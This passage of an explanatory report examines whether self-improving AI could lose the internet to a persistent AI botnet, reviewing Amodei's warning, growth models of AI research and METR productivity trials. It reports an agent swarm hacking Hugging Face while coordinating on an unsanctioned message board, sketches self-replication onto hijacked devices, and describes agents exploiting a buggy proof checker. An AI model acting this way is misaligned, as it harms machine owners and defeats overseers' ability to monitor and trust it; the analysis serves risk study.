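# Could self-improving AI take the internet out of human control within a few years?

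## The claim and the steps it depends on

On September 12, 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking his own industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) Amodei gives two separate reasons. One is speed. Since roughly the summer, by his account, AI has improved drastically faster, mainly because AI systems now do a growing part of the work of building their successors. The usual name for this feedback is recursive self-improvement: AI helps build better AI, which in turn is better at building AI. The other reason is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated the attack on what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, call an unsanctioned message board.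 (An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. A swarm is many agents working on a shared aim and exchanging messages.)

The Hugging Face agents showed misalignment, meaning that they pursued aims or used means their developers did not intend, but they did little economic damage. Amodei's warning about the internet is about future agents that are just as misaligned but much more skilled. He worries that in 6 to 12 months they "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked machines under common command. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without guardrails.

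Amodei claims that a swarm might have the necessary skills between March and September 2027. He gives no probability that a swarm would use them or that defenders would fail to stop it. Some press coverage missed this distinction. Tom's Guide, in *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* (2026), ran a headline that applied the 6 to 12 months to the takeover itself. A reader can accept Amodei's claim and still think a takeover unlikely. If September 2027 passes without any sign of a takeover, that wouldn't prove him wrong, because an unused ability leaves few traces. To test the claim, someone has to measure the ability directly, then separately assess everything else that must go wrong for a takeover to happen.

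Amodei proposes pacing AI development, which he distinguishes from halting it. Companies would keep training models but take the time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would verify that they had. Each leading company would give a team of independent evaluators the same ongoing access as employees, covering training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to providing this access, including desks, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026). Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, for which US firms might need antitrust waivers. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, though Amodei is less hopeful about this. TechRadar's *Anthropic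 CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* (2026) quotes him calling a global pause agreement "unlikely" and arguing that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible so that they have room to slow down. But a larger lead improves safety only if those who hold it are willing to slow down and let it shrink.

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023. He says the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous model might go wrong. He now favors slowing down because current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, which makes them worth studying. He thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

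Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all voiced support for a slowdown, but the security executive Pankit Desai said competition would keep the companies from stopping (Das, *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*, 2026). President Trump rejected the idea within two days (SC Media, *Trump pushes back on Anthropic CEO's call for an AI slowdown*, 2026). In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used internal data in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment gave an early indication of what embedded evaluators might do, but Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish described it as separate from the promised scheme (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

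### From Turing to the closed loop

The worry is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip people. The machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another warning from the same year, in which Turing allowed that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. The botnet worry concerns a case in which that remedy fails because the machines to switch off belong to millions of other people.

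The feedback loop comes from the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's premises don't establish how fast the explosion would be. It could be slow if each improvement is harder to make than the last.

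In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe how the company's own work has changed. Until 2023 people wrote the code. From 2023 they pasted in short snippets from chatbots. In 2025 coding agents began to write and edit whole files, and by mid-2026 agents were running code themselves and handing hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, "Closing the loop", dated "20XX?", agents build and train the models. Favaro and Clark write that the remaining gap is in judgment, since people still choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Clark told Axios, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), that he expected progress to speed up in the coming years.

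"Recursive self-improvement" is used in two senses, which causes some confusion. Favaro and Clark reserve the term for the end of the scale, where an AI system designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and in June they wrote that Anthropic was not there yet. Three months later Amodei used it for the partial feedback that was already under way. Both statements can be true because they refer to different stages. The wider sense is more useful, but the end stage then needs its own name, the closed loop, in which AI designs and trains its successor with no human doing necessary work.

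Favaro and Clark sketch three futures. Progress might stall, because research judgment doesn't come from scaling or because chips and electricity run short. Efficiency gains might compound while people go on setting directions and judging results, which is where they think the evidence points. Or the loop might close, with AI doing all of the research itself. In the second future, people still limit the pace because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up cap the speed of the whole. If agents did 90% of the work of AI research instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, research would go only ten times faster. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck as agents produce more of it. A closed loop has no human part, so that cap goes away, and the remaining limits are the supply of computing power and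 the speed of finding better methods.

### What a model is and what a botnet is

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights. A program feeds the model some text, has it predict the next word or piece of a word, measures the error, and slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the model predicts text well. Engineers then train it further on tasks such as coding, adjusting the weights to reinforce whatever led to successful attempts.

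All of this takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. A developer can get a better model by using more compute or by raising algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields. Both depend on many human jobs. The Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026) lists people who work on theory, people who turn it into code, systems engineers who scale up small models, people who hunt for training data, and safety teams. Closing the loop means automating all these jobs, and some will take longer to automate than others. For example, an agent may be able to write all the code long before it can negotiate for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised.

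After training, a model's weights are stored as a file. Anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model, and some developers publish their weights (open-weight models). To turn a model into an agent, a programmer connects it to software that carries out the commands it writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next command. The model runs wherever its weights are loaded, but its commands can reach any machine it can log in to or break into.

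Botnets are much older than AI agents and mostly much simpler. *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site DoNews, explains Amodei's term with a recent case. In March 2026 the US Justice Department, working with German and Canadian police, acted against four botnets that had together infected over 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. The devices' owners kept paying for the electricity while the botnets' operators sold access to the devices and used them to flood websites with traffic.

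How an AI botnet would differ from an ordinary one depends on where the model's weights run. If the agents run in a data centre and send commands to hijacked cameras, whoever serves the model can cut it off. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that an ordinary botnet costs its operator little to run, whereas a swarm needs models and compute. He called this dependence a leash that defenders never had on a botnet. A company that sells access to a model can monitor what customers do with it, and attackers who run an open-weight model must still pay for chips.

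The agents escape human control if they can copy their own weights onto hijacked machines and run there. This is self-replication: a model installs and starts a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. In an October 2026 post, Anthropic argued that fairly small models might manage it by pooling cheap internet-connected devices, and that such a replicator would have no central point to shut off. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in the post, though experiments can test the claim.

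### What it would mean to lose the internet

Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security firm iVerify, told Sabin that it is more useful to ask what "take over" means operationally. People who argue about Amodei's sentence often have different events in mind.

The mildest outcome is serious disruption, in which many services fail, perhaps for days, before people restore them. Hardly anyone in the security industry disputes that this could happen. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. Diana Kelley of Noma Security told SC Media it was credible that poorly controlled agents could soon run large botnets, but she called taking over the entire internet "a huge leap".

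A botnet that nobody can remove would be much worse, because the agents would retake machines about as fast as the owners cleaned them, and normal service wouldn't come back. The botnet's initial size matters less than how fast agents capture machines compared with how fast owners clean them. A small botnet that captures machines faster than owners clean them can grow until it runs out of easy targets, and even an enormous one shrinks if it captures them more slowly.

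People could also lose control of the internet without a break-in. Companies and governments might hand so many decisions to AI systems that, in practice, people no longer direct what runs on the network. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, notes in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) that AI is already entering supply chains, the movement of money, the routing of aircraft and the deployment of armed forces. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats a permanent loss of control of this kind as a catastrophe that could happen without an acute disaster.

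The irremovable botnet is the right scenario to test because it matches Amodei's word "persistent", is more definite than gradual delegation, and sets a higher bar than a week of disruption. Loss of control of the internet therefore means that AI agents hold so many connected machines, so durably, that people cannot remove them or restore normal service in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is loose, but weeks of failed clean-up would be a borderline case and a year would clearly count. The definition omits the word "entire" because the internet runs across disparate networks and technologies, as Dhamani pointed out, and agents could make it unusable while holding a small part of it. Amodei's damage figure of hundreds of billions of dollars, less than one percent of the world's annual output, also suggests that he wasn't picturing the permanent loss of the whole internet.

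### The steps in between

Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained to Sabin that nobody has to show how they get from the concept to reality. That's a fair complaint about one sentence in an essay. Written out, the path from self-improving AI to a lost internet looks like this:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The speed-up lasts, even as easy gains run out and chips grow scarce.
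3. People's checks on AI systems fall behind.
4. Agents become able to take and hold a very large number of machines.
5. Some agents act on that ability, through misalignment or on a person's orders.
6. Defenders cannot evict them.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each link in a chain like this needs its own argument, and that evidence for one link doesn't automatically support the rest. Public debate often ignores this. The evidence that AI speeds up AI research is fairly good. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But faster research isn't evidence about whether a telecoms company can clean its compromised routers.

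Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a widening gap between what AI systems can do and what people can oversee doesn't by itself mean that control is inadequate. Safeguards may have started with margin to spare. They may also have been too weak from the start, in which case control would be inadequate even if the gap stayed constant.

Multiplying the probabilities of the six steps gives the probability of only one way of losing the internet, and it could be lost without all six happening. If each step had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have about a 26% chance, and with lower numbers it would soon look negligible. But agents could also acquire the ability to hold millions of machines while research moved at its old pace. If that ability were two years away at the old rate, doubling the rate would make it one year. The Hugging Face agents came out of a development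 process that still had people in it, and an AI doesn't need to have been trained by another AI to run a botnet. Derek Banks of Black Hills Information Security told SC Media that agents so far use techniques human attackers already know, with more speed and scale. If he is right, the ability is a matter of degree, and agents won't necessarily gain it at the point when AI research becomes a closed loop.

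Faster progress does leave less time to prepare. The same models give defenders better tools, but much of their work depends on how quickly organisations act. Favaro and Clark report that one model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find software flaws with AI. They also report that the bottleneck in cyber defence is now patching flaws rather than finding them.

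A closed loop also doesn't have to end in a takeover. A company could run one inside its own data centres without its models ever accessing an outside machine. Favaro and Clark say the models might be aligned well enough to solve safety problems that people haven't, or wise enough to halt development if they can't. They also say today's rare misbehaviour could compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. Zittrain gives a reason to take that second possibility seriously. Somebody has to define what counts as a "better" model, and in a closed loop each generation may refine the definition for the next, so models a few generations later could differ greatly from anything people chose. The loop also removes the engineers who might have noticed the drift while doing the work.

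## Mathematical models of AI speeding up AI research

Progress would accelerate, as in Good's intelligence explosion, if better AI added research effort faster than the remaining problems got harder. Otherwise it would slow down, even in a closed loop. Most recent attempts to work out which would happen start from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The model is simple enough to follow by hand, and people mostly disagree about which numbers to put into it and how much it leaves out.

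### The basic loop

Let A be algorithmic efficiency. When A doubles, developers can train an equally good model with half the compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a sense of the pace: the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. That's a doubling roughly every nine months. Let R be research effort, which for now means the number of human researchers. In the model,

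growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. λ (lambda) is how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it's lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate unless research effort rises to compensate.

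In most industries, research effort has had to rise a lot to keep progress from slowing. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, cites an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

Now suppose AI does all the research and the amount of compute stays fixed. Research effort then depends on how many AI researchers the chips can run, and if efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) builds the loop in this way, with AI labour equal to compute multiplied by efficiency. R is now proportional to A, so the equation becomes

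growth rate of A = c′ · A^(λ−β)

where c′ is a new constant that includes the fixed amount of compute. If λ is bigger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, each gain slows the next one down. Modellers usually write the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, fizzles if r is below 1, and grows at a steady exponential rate if r is exactly 1. The ratio also has a plain meaning: it's how many times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

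Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the condition for accelerating progress with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. One AI takes 2 months to write the 2 papers needed to double efficiency, after which the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only 3 papers, it takes 1.5 months, and later ones are faster still. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the number of papers needed more than doubles each time the workforce doubles.

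### A worked example

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling after the loop closes takes 6 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. This factor is 0.87 at r = 1.2 and 1.23 at r = 0.7. The table gives the total time to reach each level of efficiency.

| Efficiency compared with the start | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
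| 4 times | 11 months | 12 months | 13 months |
| 8 times | 16 months | 18 months | 22 months |
| 16 times | 20 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 32 times | 23 months | 30 months | 47 months |

Even in an accelerating loop with r = 1.2, five doublings take almost two years, only seven months less than at a steady pace. Over the 6 to 12 months that Amodei has in mind, whether r is above or below 1 makes little difference, since the accelerating loop reaches a fourfold gain only about two months before the fizzling one. The length of the first doubling matters far more. If it took one month, every figure in the table would be a sixth as large, and even the fizzling loop would reach a 32-fold gain in about eight months.

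Setting β to 1 simplifies the arithmetic, but at r = 1.2 it also makes λ 1.2, so doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Economists usually keep λ at or below 1. Setting λ to 1 while keeping r at 1.2 changes little, since each doubling then takes 0.89 times as long as the last and five take 24 months. The difference is larger when progress slows down. Eth and Davidson ignore duplicated effort, which amounts to setting λ to 1, and in their version each doubling at r = 0.7 takes 35% longer than the last, compared with 23% when β is 1.

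If r stayed at 1.2 forever, the doublings in the example would shorten so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after about 46 months, which is impossible. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall towards zero as software approaches the best that a fixed amount of hardware can do. They see no good reason to think this limit is just above the level at which AI can replace human researchers, so software might improve a lot before the loop slows.

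The model also describes a rather narrow kind of explosion, in which the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls it an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and treats it as something of a lower bound because real AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. But it is a lower bound only if research labour is the only scarce input, and many of the objections to the model are about other inputs.

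### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by looking at how much human effort has raised efficiency so far. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, R^λ must be rising as fast as A^β, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a tripling every year for both and get r = 1, which is the threshold.

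The answer depends heavily on the inputs. The same paper lists published estimates of efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold a year, for the initial training of small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole development process. If research effort triples every year, 1.5-fold growth gives an r of about 0.4, which is a clear fizzle, while tenfold growth gives an r of about 2.1, which is a fast explosion.

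Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated r for several fields that resemble AI research to different degrees. Eth and Davidson report central values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for how efficiently systems learn from trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. They give the most weight to image recognition, where the range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. The newest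 estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), is lower, at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which is some evidence for an accelerating loop, but they share several weaknesses. Epoch's analysis measured research effort by counting researchers, so it misses changes in the average researcher's ability. Its image-recognition estimate is based on the compute needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run each one, though developers often reduce both at once.

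The bigger problem is that computing power grew throughout the period the data come from. Some of the progress credited to researchers in the estimates may have come from having more chips to try ideas on. Researchers may also have found easy gains each time they could work at a larger scale of computing, which they couldn't do with fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson start from the historical figures and raise their best guess for r to between 1 and 4, because those figures omit some kinds of improvement. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. Both adjustments are plausible, but they are educated guesses, and they change r by more than the distance between most of the estimates and the threshold.

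### How much progress in a year

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford institute Forethought, has also estimated how far the loop would go before stopping. In March 2025 he thought it would most likely compress three years of AI progress, and possibly as many as ten, into one. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Todd calls Davidson's model the most complete he has seen of both the returns to research and the constraints that eventually stop the loop. Todd gives the example of a company with 10 million digital workers. The number of AI models that a given set of chips can run has more than tripled each year, so three years of progress in one year would give the company about 270 million workers.

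A 27-fold gain is not quite five doublings, which take nearly two years in the worked example even when progress accelerates. Davidson's scenario therefore requires a faster start. Eth and Davidson argue that this could happen once AI can do all the research, because a company could suddenly have the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They roughly estimate that this could cut the doubling time of AI software from about six months to one or two months. With a one-month start, their example with r = 0.7, in which progress slows, still produces about a 30-fold gain in a bit under a year. In their example with r = 3, the doubling time falls below five days.

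This makes r less decisive than the debate about it suggests. A loop that eventually slows down could still produce a year in which AI changes faster than people can respond. Todd notes that people initially discussed whether an explosion might happen literally overnight, but that few now find this plausible because experiments and training runs take time.

### A loop with several links

In the basic model, better algorithms turn directly into more research. Cunningham and colleagues split this process into three steps: more research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. The product of the three elasticities measures the loop's strength, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates without any more people or chips.

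They then apply the model to real data, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The historical relation between compute and the index implies that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain also doubles research effort, which works out to roughly 15% more effort per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so to sustain the loop, the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

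The actual figure has been about 9% per point since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues calculated this from a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic engineers reported, and they consider that gain very likely an overestimate. At 9%, doubling efficiency increases research effort by only about 50%, so by this calculation the loop can't yet sustain itself. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the latest points have probably added more than the early ones, since the models of early 2025 helped researchers so little that studies disagreed about whether they helped at all. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

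They also consider accelerations that are lopsided or short. AI might speed up only some parts of the work, such as making code run faster. Code that already uses its chip at 50% efficiency can get at most twice as fast, and the acceleration then ends unless AI starts to help elsewhere. Or AI might improve quickly in "narrow" capabilities, where a computer can check the answer, and slowly at everything else. This would be less reassuring for the internet than for the economy, because hacking could speed up along with mathematics and programming. Breaking into a computer is probably one of the easier skills to check, since an attack either gets in or doesn't.

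Another loop runs through revenue. More capable AI earns more money, which companies spend on chips and data that make AI more capable again. Cunningham and colleagues show that this could accelerate AI progress even if the software loop alone were too weak to do so. The acceleration would be slower, though, because companies have to build data centres and chip factories, so it is less relevant to a warning about the next year.

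### Delays between generations

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) compares AI self-improvement to an epidemic. An infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case, and improvements in AI compound if each one leads to more than one equally large improvement in the next generation. Burtsev's reproduction number is χa/σ, where a is how much a gain in AI capability could boost later research, χ (chi) is the fraction of that boost that survives testing, integration and training, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder.

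The formula doesn't include the number of researchers or the size of the budget. In Burtsev's basic model, a company can speed up its research by spending more without bringing the loop any closer to sustaining itself, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold may look like ordinary progress for a while. So METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier doesn't by itself show that the loop has crossed the threshold.

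The model also includes the delay between finding an improvement and having a better research system as a result. This delay limits how fast improvements can compound. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the extra gain can't double more often than about every ten months, however much research the company does. To go faster, the company must shorten the delay or strengthen the feedback. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, although developers can also keep improving a model after its initial training. Eth and Davidson suggest that a company could use a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to make its models ten times larger and finish each run in a third of the time. They expect training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it.

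Burtsev runs several scenarios to compare the mechanisms, with settings chosen to show different kinds of behaviour, not to forecast dates. Without any feedback, AI reaches roughly human-level breadth after 24 years and takes another 72 to reach superintelligence. With feedback too weak to sustain itself, superintelligence still arrives about 22 years sooner than without feedback. With very strong feedback, human-level AI takes four and a half years and superintelligence less than six months more. If feedback pushes the reproduction number above 1, the number eventually falls back below 1 as research gets harder, though a scientific breakthrough could restart the process.

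Companies learn from each other's papers, tools and staff. Burtsev points out that if enough of each company's progress leaks to the others, the industry as a whole can cross the threshold while every company stays below it. Auditors who looked inside only one company would miss this.

### Scarce chips and human work

The main objection to all these models is that AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only about 10% for the final training of models. A thousand times as many researchers sharing the same chips wouldn't run a thousand times as many experiments. People may also keep doing some of the work, because AI can't do it well enough or because nobody is willing to hand it over.

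The simplest version of this limit is Amdahl's law, which caps research at ten times its old speed if AI does 90% of the work instantly. For any automated share s, the cap is

1/(1−s)

At 99% automation, the cap on the speed-up rises to a hundredfold. The cap is the same whether the remaining work is a person reading results or a chip running an experiment. This is a serious obstacle to an explosion that never slows down, but much less of one to a few very fast years, because a tenfold speed-up would fit a year of today's progress into about five weeks.

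The formula also assumes that research needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, so doing more of one task never makes up for doing less of another. Tadepalli's model allows some substitution between tasks. With the degree of substitution used in the paper's calibration, and an unlimited supply of AI labour for the automated tasks, the ceiling at 90% automation is about 370-fold instead of tenfold. AI labour is limited in practice, but the comparison shows how strongly the tenfold ceiling depends on the assumption of fixed proportions.

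The ceiling also rises as AI learns to do more of the tasks. Tadepalli built the model because the basic version treats research effort as a single pool, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In the task version, AI must be able to do a growing share of the tasks (capability) and do them with less compute (efficiency). If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress, while improving only capability forces the company to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. An explosion is possible even though the share of automated work never quite reaches 100%, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough.

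Capability seems to be improving fast enough. Tadepalli estimates its returns at 3.45, where anything above 1 is sufficient, using the growing length of the tasks that models can complete. Efficiency is the tighter constraint, at 1.07, and the intervals for both estimates extend below 1. An explosion occurs in 49% of the paper's simulations. The condition for an explosion describes what happens in the long run if current relationships hold, so 49% isn't the chance of one by any particular date. Tadepalli also leaves out the compute for experiments and training, so the 49% doesn't address the objection that experiments are the real bottleneck.

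Genewein and colleagues are less worried about research getting harder. Chip research needed 18 times as many people to keep its pace, and training and hiring them took decades, whereas a company could run 18 times as many digital researchers within hours by taking chips from other work. They accept that this speeds up only the thinking, and that digital researchers would still have to wait for the results of larger and larger experiments.

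Genewein and colleagues see a more awkward problem in evaluation. To improve itself, an AI system needs a way to tell better versions from worse ones, and nobody has a good general test for systems that outperform people. Under enough pressure, agents also find flaws in whatever test they are given. They describe a case study in which agents had to prove hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found that a bug in the automated proof checker let it replace the problem with a trivial one. The trick spread to other agents, though some objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. A self-improvement loop that relied on flawed scores would stall or produce systems that scored higher without being better. If people had to check every step to prevent this, progress would again depend on human work that hasn't sped up.

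### Can AI get by with fewer experiments?

Eth and Davidson answer the compute objection by arguing that AI researchers could get more out of each experiment. They could catch bugs before a run starts, choose the most informative tests and stop a run as soon as the result is clear. Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. Researchers can learn about large systems from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also shift towards methods that need little compute, such as better instructions and tools for existing models.

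The small experiments may not show whether a new method works at a larger scale, which is harder to find out than how well a known method will work there. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress so far has mostly benefited large models, so a company with fixed compute might run out of useful discoveries. More hopefully, they suggest that companies have looked for methods that suit more chips because they have been getting more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, AI researchers might look for methods that suit small training runs, and find them.

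There is little direct evidence on whether researchers can substitute for compute. Whitfill and another economist, Cheryl Wu, tried to estimate this from how companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues report that the answer depends on what counts as an adequate experiment. The limited data suggest that software progress alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Compute needn't prevent one if small experiments remain informative. The price data can't show which kind of experiment is needed.

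A shortage of training data could also slow AI research. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers have got around this by having models make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This approach suits AI research fairly well, because agents can change a training method and measure the result, but it is harder to use in biology, where measurements are slow and expensive. A data shortage therefore seems more likely to make progress uneven across fields than to stop AI from speeding up AI research.

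### Numbers that only the companies have

The models mostly agree on what would make progress accelerate. They give different answers because nobody outside the AI companies knows the inputs, so more modelling won't settle much of the disagreement. Tadepalli calculates that learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, while learning all the other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion happens in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

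Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for that rate, for the split of research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and for direct measures of how much AI contributes, such as its share of technical advances. They found no public data on spending to run AI researchers. That spending is also changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so estimates of r based on data up to 2024 may already be out of date. Burtsev would also ask for the length of a development cycle, the fraction of AI-made improvements that reach the next model, and how much companies gain from each other's work.

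A company could test the compute objection directly by giving its teams random amounts of research labour and experimental compute, then comparing how much progress they made. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this would be expensive and suggest replacing some of the people with AI agents. The company could also ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

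Good measurements could show whether each new AI model adds more to research than the previous one did, which is the earliest warning available from the mathematical models. They would describe the loop only as it is now, so they couldn't show how far software is from its limits or whether the last few human tasks will be easy or very hard to automate. Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, want governments to consider making companies report such figures to regulators and outside auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish some of these figures without waiting for a law.

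## Experiments that measure AI doing AI research

Outside researchers can measure part of the self-improvement loop without waiting for AI companies to publish figures. They set a task, have people or AI agents work on it under fixed conditions, and compare the scores. Some of the first experiments timed programmers, because much of AI research is writing and debugging code.

### Programmers with and without AI

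METR ran a randomized trial in the first half of 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Developers have long since replaced the tools it tested, so the trial is now mostly of historical interest.

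METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help. Tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR doesn't trust these numbers much, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Those are the tasks on which AI saves the most time, so the trial probably underestimates the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. And some developers ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was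 busy, so it was hard to measure how long each task took.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) finds that AI sped developers up by about 6% overall, and by 5% to 25% depending on the context. Assumptions chosen to favour AI raise the overall estimate to about 20%, still far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported for themselves. The engineers were using newer models, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but METR's first trial found that developers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable.

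METR is considering running shorter, better-paid experiments, using fixed tasks, and randomizing people instead of tasks. It also tests agents working alone, which doesn't require recruiting people who are willing to give up their AI tools.

### Improving a training procedure

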